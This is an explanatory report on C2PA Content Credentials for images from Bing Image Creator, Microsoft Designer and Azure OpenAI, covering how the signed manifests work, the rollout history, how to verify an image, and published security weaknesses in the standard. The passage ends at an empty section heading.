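# C2PA Content Credentials on images from Bing Image Creator, Microsoft Designer and Azure OpenAI

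## What Content Credentials are and why Microsoft adopted them

Content Credentials are signed records, attached to an image or other media file, that show where the file came from and what has happened to it since. They follow an open technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft founded with five other organisations in 2021. The standard is also called C2PA. Since September 2023 Microsoft has attached these records to images from its AI tools. The tools include Bing Image Creator, a website that turns a written description into an image; Microsoft Designer, an app for making graphics and social media posts; and Azure OpenAI, a cloud service that businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software.

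The general term for such information is provenance, the origin and history of a piece of content. The caption under a newspaper photograph and the date a camera writes into a file are both provenance data of a sort, but the reader can't tell whether someone has changed them. Content Credentials use cryptography to make such changes detectable.

### The parts of a credential

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) includes a picture that Designer made when asked for people using an AI system to farm a corn field. For a picture like this, Microsoft's software writes a few statements, such as that AI created it and when. C2PA calls each statement an assertion. The software also computes a hash of the image, which is a short value that a fixed formula produces from the image data. The same data always give the same value, and changing a single pixel gives a different one. The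 software puts the assertions and the hash into one record, called the manifest.

Then Microsoft signs the manifest using a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the manifest's contents. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches those exact contents. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key.

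A public key is a number that doesn't identify its owner. A signing certificate is a digital document that ties the key to a named organisation, and a certificate authority issues it after vetting that organisation. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, which also protect websites and signed PDF files. The authorities form a hierarchy in which one vouches for another. The software that checks a manifest, called a validator, follows this chain until it reaches an issuer or signer on its trust list, which holds the ones it accepts.

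The hash, the signature and the trust list each detect a different kind of forgery. If someone paints a flood over the corn, the validator recomputes the hash and finds that it no longer matches the value in the manifest. If the forger leaves the picture alone but edits an assertion so that a camera appears to have taken it, the signature fails. A forger could also replace the manifest with a new one that has a correct hash and a valid signature from a home-made certificate in Microsoft's name. The hash and signature would both pass, and only the trust list would expose the fraud, because no accepted authority issued the certificate. If someone deletes the manifest, the validator has nothing to check.

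Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a draft extension to the standard, explains that the signature belongs to the vendor whose software or hardware made the record. The manifest on the corn-field picture therefore identifies Microsoft but not the person who typed the request. A valid manifest also does not make a picture true. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

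### Other ways to mark an image

Ordinary metadata has recorded similar information for decades, but without a signature. Cameras write Exif data into photographs, and news agencies use fields defined by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). Anyone can change either kind of metadata without leaving a trace in the file.

In May 2023, several companies announced labels for AI images within weeks of one another. Google and Midjourney, the maker of a popular image generator, chose plain IPTC metadata. IPTC (2023) observed that Microsoft's plan went further, because digital certificates would let people verify who had added the metadata and when. The label itself could be the same in both cases, since version 1.3 of the C2PA standard uses IPTC's vocabulary for marking images made with generative AI. Horvitz (2024), in *Together*, likens Microsoft's digital seal to the wax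 on the back of an envelope.

To add an invisible watermark, an encoder changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder later reads the hidden signal. Because the signal is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot, which creates a new file without the original's metadata. Some watermarks carry only a reference number that links to a fuller record stored elsewhere. Horvitz points out that an attacker can keep altering a watermarked image until the detector finds nothing.

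Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file. Software computes a hash from the picture and looks for it in a database of hashes computed earlier. The hash in a manifest changes with even the smallest edit, which is how it reveals tampering, but a fingerprint is supposed to stay the same through minor edits so that near copies still match. This tolerance occasionally produces a false match between different pictures, and Young and colleagues recommend that a person review each candidate.

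A screenshot of the corn-field picture doesn't include the manifest. A watermark, if Microsoft had put one in, might still be readable, and a fingerprint might still be used to find the original if someone had stored its value beforehand.

### Origins in news publishing

The design grew out of a conversation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in early 2019. Eric Horvitz, now Microsoft's chief scientific officer, recounts in a post for Microsoft (2021) that he and the director of a major news organisation went through several deepfakes in which AI had made political leaders appear to say things they never said. The director asked what they could do. After the trip, Horvitz sketched an answer and took it to colleagues at Microsoft Research who worked on signal processing and security. He wanted to know whether a system could follow footage from the camera to the viewer's screen and return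 a pass or a fail depending on whether anyone had altered it beyond the normal changes of production and transmission.

In *AMP* (Authentication of Media via Provenance), England, Malvar and colleagues (2020) described a system they had built to certify media. They argued that software that looks for traces of forgery may help in the short term but is "destined to fail" as forgeries improve. Because they expected that soon neither people nor algorithms would reliably tell fake from real, they proposed that publishers certify what is genuine.

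AMP already uses much of today's vocabulary. A publisher hashes its media, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest under an X.509 certificate. AMP hashes video in short chunks because, with one hash for a whole film, a player would have to download the entire file before it could check any of it.

Re-encoding was the harder problem. Delivery networks and social media sites convert video to suit each screen and connection, and every conversion changes the data and breaks the match. AMP offered more than one way round this:

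- The company that converts the file can sign a further manifest that points back to the original.
- A database keeps copies of manifests, so that a player can look one up when a file arrives without it.
- The publisher can hide a watermark in the media, with an identifier that leads back to the right manifest.

So the people who designed the system expected manifests to go missing from the start, and planned for it.

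On 1 September 2020, two months before a US presidential election, Microsoft announced two tools in *New steps to combat disinformation* (Burt and Horvitz, 2020). The first estimated the chance that a photo or video was fake and was meant to help during the coming election. The second was intended for the longer term and followed AMP's approach. Producers could use a tool in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to add hashes and certificates to their content as metadata, and reader software, such as a browser extension, could check them. The BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada and the New York Times would test the second technology with Microsoft under the name Project Origin.

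Adobe was leading a separate effort, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which focused more on letting creators claim authorship of their work. On 22 February 2021 Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC joined the chip companies Arm and Intel and the photo-verification firm Truepic to found C2PA. According to the founding announcement by C2PA (2021), the new body would unify the technical specifications, while the two older projects would continue to work on prototypes, education and adoption. A draft specification followed in September 2021. Project Origin has since dissolved into other organisations. Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* states that the project's technical specification is now part of C2PA and that its news work moved to IPTC, which keeps a list of verified news publishers.

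Labelling AI images came later. Young and colleagues describe the original prototype as a way to certify authentic media, such as news reports, and the disclosure of AI content as a use that C2PA has added since. Horvitz writes in a 2024 essay that the methods had the explicit goal of helping people cope with AI-generated content. Both accounts can be true because AI fakes were the problem from the beginning, and the first remedy was to certify real news so that it could be told apart from fakes, which would have no certification.

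A newspaper benefits when readers can see its manifest, so it has good reason to protect it. The same cryptography is used to label AI images, but someone who wants to pass one off as a photograph benefits when the manifest is removed. The label on an AI image therefore reaches the viewer only if everyone who handles the file leaves it in place, including anyone with a motive to remove it.

### The rollout from 2023

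At its Build developer conference on 23 May, Microsoft (2023) promised provenance features for Designer and Bing Image Creator "in the coming months". The features would sign content with metadata about its origin and let users verify whether AI had generated an image or video.

On 21 September, Microsoft (2023) announced Content Credentials for all AI-generated images in Bing, with the time and date of creation, and said that Paint and Designer would follow. The announcement covered only images, although Microsoft had also mentioned video in May. Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* from the following week list the feature among those that had shipped since 15 September. Images made before September are unlikely to have a manifest, and there are many of them. In early October, when Microsoft opened OpenAI's DALL-E 3 image model to everyone in Bing, it said people had made over a billion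 images with Bing Image Creator.

The dates for the other products are less exact. By the end of 2023, Microsoft was automatically attaching credentials in Designer, in Paint and to DALL-E 3 images in Azure OpenAI, according to the 2024 transparency report. DALL-E 3 only reached Azure on 15 November, as a public preview (Beatman, 2023, *Azure OpenAI Service Announces New Models and Multimodal Advancements at Microsoft Ignite*), so Microsoft began attaching credentials there between then and the end of the year. Microsoft now also attaches them to images from GPT-image-1, a later OpenAI model, and customers do not have to switch anything on, according to its Azure documentation.

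In March 2026 Microsoft also began putting its own model, MAI-Image-2, into Bing Image Creator and its AI assistant, Copilot. A year earlier, almost all the images in those two products had come from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s MAI-Image-2 enters the top three AI image generators in the world* (2026). Microsoft's 2023 announcements about "all" images were made before this change, so anyone who needs to know whether a particular picture has Content Credentials should check the file.

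In its transparency report, Microsoft argued in general terms that people find it increasingly hard to recognise AI images, that labels are one response, and that the matter was pressing in 2024 because more people would vote that year than in any before. The company wanted the credentials to give people context and let them judge images for themselves. "Our approach is not to tell consumers what content is trustworthy," Jessica Young, a Microsoft policy manager, said in *Fighting deepfakes with more transparency about AI*, a company feature from October 2024. Legal pressure has since grown. Young and colleagues list the EU AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act among the laws that require AI companies to mark generated images, with both sets of duties due to start in August 2026.

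At Build in 2023, Microsoft correctly described the feature as signed metadata, but in September it misleadingly called it an "invisible digital watermark", a phrase it repeated in the Bing release notes. The press accepted this description. PetaPixel's *Microsoft’s New AI Hub ‘Copilot’ is Powered by Dall-E 3* (2023) likened the feature to Google's SynthID, which, unlike Content Credentials, hides a signal in the pixels. MSPoweruser's *With content credentials feature on Bing, Microsoft will slap identifiers on AI-generated images* (2023) said that software could detect the mark and that users could find an image's original creators, although the signature identifies only Microsoft.

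The metadata is invisible to anyone looking at the picture, but a reader who took "watermark" literally would wrongly expect it to survive a screenshot. The confusion continued after the announcements. When Microsoft later added actual invisible watermarks to DALL-E images in Azure, Neowin's *Invisible watermarks are coming to images generated using DALL-E on Azure OpenAI* described them as a manifest attached to the image.

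## How Microsoft's manifest is made and what it says

Microsoft has published the fields it writes to Content Credentials in Azure OpenAI, so the process is easier to follow from prompt to file there than in Microsoft's other tools that attach credentials. Microsoft's documentation covers some of the steps, and the C2PA standard, on which it bases its credentials, is the best guide to the rest.

### From prompt to file

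Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI image generation models* includes a short Python program that uses the GPT-image-1 model to generate "a close-up of a bear walking through the forest". The program sends this prompt to Microsoft's servers with a size, a quality setting and a file format. A filter checks the prompt before the model generates the picture, and it can also block the finished picture. The request contains nothing about Content Credentials because Microsoft applies them automatically.

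The server software first writes the assertions. For the bear image, they record that AI generated it, which service made it and when. Microsoft documents this step and gives the values.

Next the software computes the hash. This step is inferred from the standard, because Microsoft calls the Azure credentials "tamper-evident" without explaining how the hash works. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), a white paper for developers, every standard manifest must contain exactly one assertion that ties it to the content by a hash. One common method hashes the file's bytes but skips the space for the manifest, because inserting the manifest would otherwise change the hashed data and the hash would never match.

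The software then lists the assertions, with a hash of each one, in a structure that the C2PA standard calls the claim. It signs the claim, so one signature protects all the assertions. The signature is documented for Azure, where Microsoft signs with a certificate that traces back to Azure OpenAI.

The standard also allows for an outside timestamp. The signer sends a hash to an independent authority, which adds the time from its own clock, signs both and returns them. Certificates expire, but with a timestamp a validator can establish years later that the signer's certificate was valid on the day of signing. Microsoft's description of the Azure manifest mentions only a time that Microsoft records, so it is unclear whether the bear image also gets an outside timestamp.

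Finally, the software attaches the manifest to the image. C2PA uses a container format called JUMBF, which fits inside JPEG files, PDFs, video and other formats, but the standard also allows a separate "sidecar" file. Microsoft says only that the manifest is attached to the image. It is almost certainly inside the file, because Azure's response contains image data and no separate manifest.

The service returns the image to the customer as base64, which encodes binary data as text. The customer's program decodes the text and saves the bytes.

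### What the manifest contains and leaves out

Microsoft lists three fields for Azure images. C2PA's white paper recommends a fuller set for AI images in general:

| Information | Azure field and value | C2PA's structure for AI images |
|---|---|---|
| AI made the image | "description": "AI Generated Image" | "digitalSourceType", with a standard IPTC value |
| The tool | "softwareAgent": "Azure OpenAI DALL-E" or "Azure OpenAI ImageGen" | "softwareAgent", with a name and, in C2PA's examples, a version |
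| The time | "when": the time Microsoft created the credentials | "when": the time of creation |
| New image or edit of an existing one | Not listed | "c2pa.created" or "c2pa.opened" |
| The model | Not listed | "c2pa.ai-disclosure" (optional) |
| Prompt, reference images and settings | Not listed | "inputTo" ingredients (optional) |
| The area that AI changed | Not listed | Coordinates of the region (optional) |

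Microsoft calls its three fields "key pieces of information", so a real file may contain more. It must contain at least one more, since the list omits the hash the standard requires. C2PA presents its paper as guidance, so an image that departs from it may still conform to the standard.

The difference in the first row matters most to anyone who sorts images automatically. People understand "AI Generated Image", but C2PA treats "digitalSourceType" as the main signal for software. The field holds a web address from IPTC's vocabulary, and an address ending in "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" means a model created the whole image without using existing media as its main input. A program that looks only for this address would miss Microsoft's English phrase. Azure customers who depend on automatic labels can check whether one of their own files also contains the address.

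The phrase may also be too broad. GPT-image models can edit an uploaded photograph as well as create a new picture. C2PA has a separate value, "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", for existing work changed with AI. The manifest for such an edit should start with "c2pa.opened" and refer to the original, and it can give the pixel coordinates of the altered area. Microsoft says that all generated images get the same description, but it does not say whether this includes edited photographs. If it does, a viewer can't tell from the description alone whether the model generated an entire street scene or removed one parked car from a real photograph.

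"Azure OpenAI ImageGen" is similarly general. It covers the whole GPT-image-1 series, so it doesn't identify the exact model. C2PA's disclosure assertion can include the model's name, a link to the model and the degree of human oversight, but only the type of model is mandatory.

None of the three Azure fields contains the prompt or the customer's name. C2PA lets developers record the full "recipe" for an image, including the random seed, a number that helps reproduce the result. But it warns that prompts may contain personal information and tells developers to get the author's consent before embedding one. A prompt that describes a patient or an unreleased product could do harm in a public file.

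These values apply to Azure, and Microsoft's consumer products may write different ones. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* for Bing Image Creator does not mention Content Credentials. The nearest public example is a manifest captured from Paint. CyberInsider reports that it contained the name of a Microsoft watermarking algorithm and an identifier that Paint also hides in the pixels. Azure's list includes neither, so an Azure manifest is a poor guide to the exact fields in one from Bing Image Creator or Designer.

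### Which products and models have credentials today

Microsoft has changed the models behind Azure OpenAI and Bing Image Creator since it began attaching credentials, and its documentation has not kept pace.

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in Azure on 4 March 2026, and existing installations no longer work. An Azure image marked "Azure OpenAI DALL-E" should therefore date from before then. Customers can now choose between GPT-image-1, its smaller "mini" version, GPT-image-1.5 and GPT-image-2. Microsoft's page on Azure credentials once covered only DALL-E and now also covers the GPT-image-1 series, but not GPT-image-2. Microsoft's *GPT-image-2* (2026), the model's entry in the Azure catalogue, lists among the safety measures that "all image output will attach C2PA data". The entry does not give the fields, so the value of "softwareAgent" for GPT-image-2 remains unconfirmed.

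Microsoft's page on Azure credentials applies only to the classic version of the web portal for Foundry, the Microsoft platform that includes Azure OpenAI. Images made through the new portal may still have credentials, since the same page opens with a general statement that all AI-generated images from Azure OpenAI include them, and the catalogue entry for GPT-image-2 lists no such limit. A customer who uses the new portal should check an image before promising anyone that the manifest is there.

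Microsoft also sells its own image models on Foundry, where MAI-Image-2.6 and a faster version, MAI-Image-2.6-Flash, became generally available on 27 October (Microsoft, 2026). The statement about Azure OpenAI images doesn't cover them because they are not OpenAI models, and Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) does not mention C2PA. Microsoft may well attach credentials to their output anyway, but a company that switches from GPT-image-2 to MAI-Image-2.6 within Foundry loses the written assurance it had.

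Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of which models Bing Image Creator uses. *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, from July 2026, announced that the site was "100% in-house by default" and ran end to end on MAI-Image-2.5. The Microsoft FAQ says users can choose between two models but lists three: DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and MAI-Image-2.5-Flash. It also says GPT-4o does all the editing of uploaded pictures. The FAQ looks like a partly updated older page, so the July announcement is probably the better guide to the default. Microsoft's 2023 promise about Bing images predates the MAI models.

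The FAQ also says that when a prompt resembles a recent one, Bing may show a saved picture instead of making a new one. A manifest on that picture would presumably contain the time the picture was made, which would be before the current user's request.

For Designer, Microsoft says it adds information to the metadata of images made or altered with AI in Microsoft 365, even when the user has turned off the visible watermark, but it does not say there that it signs this metadata. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report is still the clearer commitment, since it named Designer among the products with Content Credentials. It is unclear which model Designer uses today.

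### What an Azure customer has to do

An Azure customer's work begins when the signed image arrives, because ordinary software can lose the manifest without any warning.

The manifest can be lost as early as the first save. The Python program that requests the bear writes the bytes from Microsoft straight to disk, which keeps the manifest. Another sample on the same Microsoft page opens the image and saves it with Pillow, a widely used Python image library. Pillow builds a new file from the pixels, so a developer who copies this sample should expect to lose the manifest, although the picture looks identical. The sample then uploads the new file for editing, so the editing service would receive a picture with no record of where it came from. Writing the original bytes to disk first avoids both problems.

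Resizing has the same effect. seunghyeonlab's *How to keep C2PA Content Credentials* (2026), a developer's blog post, demonstrates this with a DALL-E 3 picture from ChatGPT. The developer first confirms that the original has a credential, then uses Pillow to shrink the picture to fit within 512 by 512 pixels and save it as a JPEG. The new file has no manifest. The resizing takes three lines of code, and many websites run similar code on every upload to make thumbnails.

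Copying the old manifest into the thumbnail would not repair it. The hash in that manifest belongs to the full-size file, so a validator would report a mismatch. A customer who needs the thumbnail to have a credential must add a new manifest that refers to the old one:

1. Keep the file from Azure exactly as it arrived, and make changes to a copy.
2. When the copy is finished, use software that can write C2PA manifests to create a new one. It should start with "c2pa.opened", name the Azure file as the parent and list the changes.
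3. Sign the new manifest with the customer's own certificate, because Microsoft's signature covers only the original.

The new file then contains both records, with Microsoft vouching for the generated image and the customer for any later changes. C2PA provides the value "humanEdits" for retouching that a designer has done by hand.

C2PA recommends adding a new manifest at significant moments, such as when a file is created or exported from an editing program, and otherwise as seldom as possible. Each signature takes computing work and may require a call to an online service. A company that crops, resizes and converts each image does not need to sign after every operation.

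If the manifest is lost and no copy of the original survives, the company may still know that the picture came from an AI model. It can then create a new manifest that lists the picture as an ingredient with the "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" label. This is weaker evidence because it relies on the company's word, without Microsoft's signature to support it.

### Why signing on a server is safer

Azure customers never handle Microsoft's private key, because the image is already signed when they receive it. Young and colleagues consider a data centre much safer for signing than a user's PC. It has many layers of protection, but they stress most that its administrators have a motive to keep the service trustworthy. A PC's administrator is usually its owner, who may be the forger. Most current operating systems let an administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest.

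A PC owner could alter a program that is supposed to sign only the pictures its own AI model makes. If the program were changed to accept a news photograph, the real photograph would get a validly signed label saying it was AI-generated. The owner could also make the program leave out the manifest, so that an AI picture has no label. Young and colleagues expect both kinds of file to appear if signing on PCs becomes common, and they worry that people would then also lose trust in manifests from secure servers.

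A Trusted Platform Module, a security chip in many PCs, can stop an attacker from copying the signing key. But a hostile program may still be able to use the chip to sign something, and protection against that is very limited. If the program signs a false assertion this way, a validator would still find a correct hash and a valid signature, because the file hasn't changed since it was signed.

A better design would also put the software that writes and signs the manifest in a protected part of the computer. Even then, an attacker could swap the picture on its way there from an ordinary application. Young and colleagues think that closing this gap on PCs would mean redesigning most applications. They consider the problem easier to solve on phones, where Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the system's restrictions and confirm that the signing program is running unmodified.

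Azure avoids the gap because Microsoft's service both makes the picture and signs the statement that AI made it. The gap is harder to avoid in Paint. Li (2026), in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*, found that on Copilot+ PCs, Windows machines with hardware for running AI models, Paint sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation but generates the picture on the PC. The picture has therefore been on a machine its owner controls before it is signed, wherever the signing happens. To prevent accidental loss of the manifest, Paint saves AI images only in formats that can keep it: PNG, JPEG, GIF and its own ".paint" format.

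Young and colleagues want to keep local signing, because someone who photographs events in a dangerous place may have no internet connection, or good reason not to use an online service. They recommend version 2.3 or later of the C2PA standard, under which a signing certificate can reflect how secure the signing device was. A validator could then treat a manifest from a laptop differently from one that Microsoft signed in a data centre.

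## How to check an image and what the result proves

Microsoft recommends two ways to check an image from Azure OpenAI. Content Credentials Verify is a public web page that reads a file and displays a summary of its manifest. The Content Authenticity Initiative also offers open-source tools, including c2patool, a command-line program that prints the manifest in more detail. The procedure is the same with either:

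1. Get the original file, because a screenshot or a copy from social media may have lost the manifest. In *Content provenance*, the guide to its own checker, OpenAI gives the same advice.
2. Open the file in the validator yourself. Some websites show a "Cr" icon on images with Content Credentials, but Young and colleagues warn that a forger can paste the icon onto any picture.
3. Read the signer. For an Azure image, Verify names Microsoft Corporation as the issuer.
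4. Read the date and time of issue. Ignore any date in the unsigned Exif metadata.
5. Read the AI statement, which for an Azure image is "AI Generated Image". If the file lists earlier versions, read the signer and statements for each of those too.
6. Read the validation state. If the validator reports a problem, the signer, date and AI statement may all be false.

Microsoft also has its own checker, a web page headed "Identify content made with Microsoft AI". It covers only content created or modified with Microsoft's AI systems. It accepts PNG, JPEG and WebP files, among others, but its list does not include GIF, one of the formats Paint uses for AI images.

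A negative result from a company's own checker is only weak evidence that the company's AI didn't make the image. In August 2026, when new Californian and EU rules on AI transparency took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported on a test of thirteen companies, including Microsoft. Seven appeared to have no public checker, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from that company.

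### What each result means

Validators word their results differently, but OpenAI's four labels cover the main cases:

| Result | OpenAI's label | What the validator found | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and trusted | "trusted" | The hash and signature match, and the certificate leads to an issuer on the trust list | The named organisation signed the file, and the protected content has not changed since |
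| Valid, but from an unlisted signer | "valid" | The hash and signature match, but the certificate does not lead to an accepted issuer | The protected content has not changed since signing, but the signer's name may be false |
| Altered since signing | "invalid" | The hash or signature does not match | Nothing in the manifest is reliable |
| No manifest | "not_present" | There is nothing to check | The image may or may not come from AI |

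An "invalid" result does not prove that anyone meant to deceive, since careless resizing can cause the same mismatch as a forgery.

The signer's name identifies the company whose service signed the image, which may not be the company that built the model. GPT-image-1 is an OpenAI model, but when a customer uses it through Azure, the signer is Microsoft Corporation. For an image from OpenAI's own service, the signer is "OpenAI OpCo, LLC".

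This difference can mislead people who use OpenAI's checker. Its Content Credentials test gives "detected" only when OpenAI signed the manifest, so an Azure image would come back as "not_detected" even though an OpenAI model made it. The checker also looks for Google's SynthID watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) says the company adds this watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, but does not mention Azure.

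### Whether Microsoft is on the trust lists

Whether a Microsoft image counts as "trusted" depends on the validator's trust list, and the main list has changed since Microsoft began signing images.

Neal Krawetz, a computer forensics specialist who runs the photo analysis site FotoForensics, examined Microsoft's certificates in *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, a post on his Hacker Factor blog dated 8 July 2024. The certificates traced back to an authority called "Microsoft Supply Chain RSA Root CA 2022". It was not in the Common CA Database, the shared list that web browsers rely on, although two other Microsoft authorities were. General certificate software therefore reported genuine Microsoft images as untrusted. FotoForensics had received more than 2,500 C2PA images, and Krawetz found the same problem in all of them, whichever company had signed them.

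The Verify tool accepted Microsoft's certificate because the Content Authenticity Initiative had recently published its own temporary list of trusted certificates. Krawetz objected that this let a small group decide whom everyone else should trust.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. The official list that replaces it has a public certificate policy, and its authorities issue certificates to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. A separate list covers timestamp authorities. If Microsoft signed an image while its certificate on the interim list was valid, the image remains valid under the older rules. C2PA planned for Verify to mark such images as relying on an older trust model, so that notice on a 2024 Bing image is not a sign of forgery.

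It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft's certificates and products are on the official C2PA lists. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product", but Microsoft's Azure documentation doesn't say this about Microsoft. Microsoft helped found C2PA, but each of its products still has to pass the conformance assessment. Readers can check by searching C2PA's public Conformance Explorer for Microsoft and looking at the validation state of a newly made image.

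The result can also depend on the validator. C2PA requires all validators to recognise its list but lets organisations add other authorities for their own purposes. A file's signer could therefore be trusted in one validator but unlisted in another.

### What a valid result proves

A valid and trusted result proves who signed the manifest and that the protected content has not changed since, but not that the manifest's statements are true. Under C2PA's technical specification, validation checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that a legitimate organisation can still sign a misleading statement.

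The statements in an Azure manifest are better supported than most. Young and colleagues argue that when Microsoft generates and signs an image online, a successful check also confirms that the statements are accurate. They are judging their own company's service, but the reasoning is sound because the same service makes the image and signs the statements.

The argument does not apply to pictures brought into a Microsoft tool from elsewhere. In his July 2024 post, Krawetz reported that a Microsoft tool had added a genuine signature to a picture that already had a forged Nikon credential. He also showed an AI-generated picture presented as a news photograph of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. It had a false attribution to a stock photo service and a genuine Microsoft signature. Verify reported no problem and did not indicate that the picture was AI-generated.

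In both cases Microsoft's signature covered the file as its software had received it, including the false history. A familiar signer on the latest manifest does not show that the older ones are accurate, so the procedure above includes reading the signer of every earlier version.

### The one-second discrepancy in Bing's images

If a Microsoft image has a timestamp from an outside authority, that time should be no earlier than Microsoft's own creation time, because the authority timestamps a finished signature.

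In *C2PA's Time Warp*, posted on Hacker Factor on 4 March 2024, Krawetz described a picture of a dog that, according to its records, was timestamped one second before it was made. The manifest named Bing Image Creator and gave the creation time as 19:34:25 GMT on 28 January 2024. The outside timestamp, from the certificate company DigiCert, was 19:34:24.

Krawetz ruled out the possibility that someone had later changed the time Microsoft recorded, because that would have broken the signature. He trusted DigiCert's clock, so his best guess was that Microsoft's clocks were off by almost a second. He found the same discrepancy in a picture from Designer, in another from Azure's DALL-E service and in most of the Microsoft images he had seen.

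Krawetz concluded that nobody can trust the times Microsoft embeds, since a clock that is wrong by one second today may be wrong by more later. A one-second discrepancy is weak evidence for that conclusion, and his list of possible causes omits rounding. If Microsoft's software rounded 24.6 seconds up to 25 while DigiCert dropped the fraction, the two times would differ even if both clocks were perfect. Rounding could not cause an error of more than a second, but a drifting clock could. Either way, the discrepancy matters only where the exact order of events is in dispute.

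In this example, Verify and c2patool both showed the time from DigiCert's timestamp next to Microsoft's name, without mentioning DigiCert. Krawetz considered this a bug because it gave the impression that Microsoft had timestamped its own work. The example also shows that Microsoft's images had outside timestamps, at least in early 2024, although Microsoft's documentation doesn't specify this.

### The 2026 security analysis

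The most thorough outside criticism of C2PA is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, April 2026), by a team from Krawetz's company, the US National Security Agency and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. The team examined version 2.2 of the standard and an early version of the conformance programme, and ran sample files through several public validators.

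*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's announcement of a talk on the work, says the researchers also tested Google's Pixel 10 phone and made formal models of C2PA's protocols. A formal model describes an exchange of messages mathematically, so researchers can work out what an attacker could change undetected.

The main examples come from Nikon, Google and the state of Arizona. The findings therefore apply to Microsoft's images only where the fault is in the standard or in the validators.

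In the models, the signer and the validator agree on the assertions but not necessarily on the outside timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. An attacker can replace the timestamp without breaking the signature, and Verify displays the new date without a warning. In March 2024, the outside timestamp was the only part of C2PA that seemed trustworthy to Krawetz.

This weakness affects any Microsoft image with an outside timestamp, but Microsoft's signed creation time offers some protection because an attacker who replaced the timestamp could not change it to match. If the date matters, a reader can compare the two times in c2patool. A gap of a second is normal for Microsoft's images from early 2024, but a gap of several days is a reason to suspect the timestamp.

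Revoked certificates are a more serious problem. An authority revokes a certificate when it should no longer be trusted, for example after someone has stolen the signing key. C2PA lets validators skip the revocation check because an online query could reveal what a person is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy better, but the standard forbids them.

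They give the example of a Nikon Z6 III that a photographer had used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

None of these examples involves a stolen Microsoft key, and Microsoft signs Azure images in data centres, where theft is harder. But if a key were stolen, some validators might keep accepting forgeries in Microsoft's name after Microsoft revoked the certificate.

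Revocation also explains much of the study's negative conclusion. In February the team wrote that C2PA achieves its limited goal of making changes to assertions detectable. In April they concluded that it achieves none of its security goals, partly because a validator may accept anything an attacker signs with a compromised key. The February finding still holds for an image signed with a key that remains secure.

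Besides the Nikon image, the team found other files that one tool accepted and another rejected. Validators also disagreed on whether an image came from AI. They can disagree about Microsoft's images too, so it makes sense to check important images with a second one.

Certificate expiry is also a problem for archives. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's pilot project passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. C2PA had stated that validators could check manifests indefinitely, even after certificates expired.

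Microsoft's images may not fail in the same way. In July 2024, Krawetz found that C2PA tools still accepted a signature from a Microsoft certificate that had expired a few months earlier. Anyone who keeps such images as records should still save the validation result with the original file.

The "protected content" in a valid result may not be the whole file, because the standard lets a signer leave parts of it outside the hash. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location out of the hash, and the researchers changed the location in a photograph without the validator detecting the change. Microsoft does not say whether it leaves any metadata out of the hash.

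Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns.

### Conformance checks and security levels

C2PA addresses doubts about products mainly through the conformance programme it launched in 2025 for validators, certificate authorities and software that writes manifests. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (July 2026) states that products must meet published security requirements and demonstrate correctness before C2PA lists them.

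Golaszewski and colleagues, however, write that the programme certifies products without technical review or defined requirements. They found that it relies largely on companies' self-reports and does not examine how a product works or its source code.

Timing and scope explain some of this disagreement. The team studied version 0.1 of the programme, which may have become stricter since. C2PA publishes security requirements for products that create manifests, but the team's more specific criticism is that it has none for validators.

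The criticism of self-reporting is harder to dismiss. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that applicants sign a legal agreement, submit evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answer staff questions. They must also describe how they store keys and prevent misuse. The page does not mention independent testing of the product.

The programme also sets two security levels, which signing certificates record. A higher level means greater confidence that what the product signs reflects its intended behaviour, but the record can still be incomplete. For example, C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at the higher level, yet the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab found that the first version left important metadata out of its signed claims.

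Microsoft's researchers support the levels but note that there is no guidance yet on how to display them (Young et al.). One platform might show the level, another might hide images with a low level, and a third might treat all valid manifests alike.

Their report came out three months before the April study but concedes some of the same points. It calls on C2PA to update its trust lists after security incidents, to avoid protecting confidence in the standard by staying silent about its weaknesses, and to have friendly testers attack the standard continually.

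### Reversal attacks

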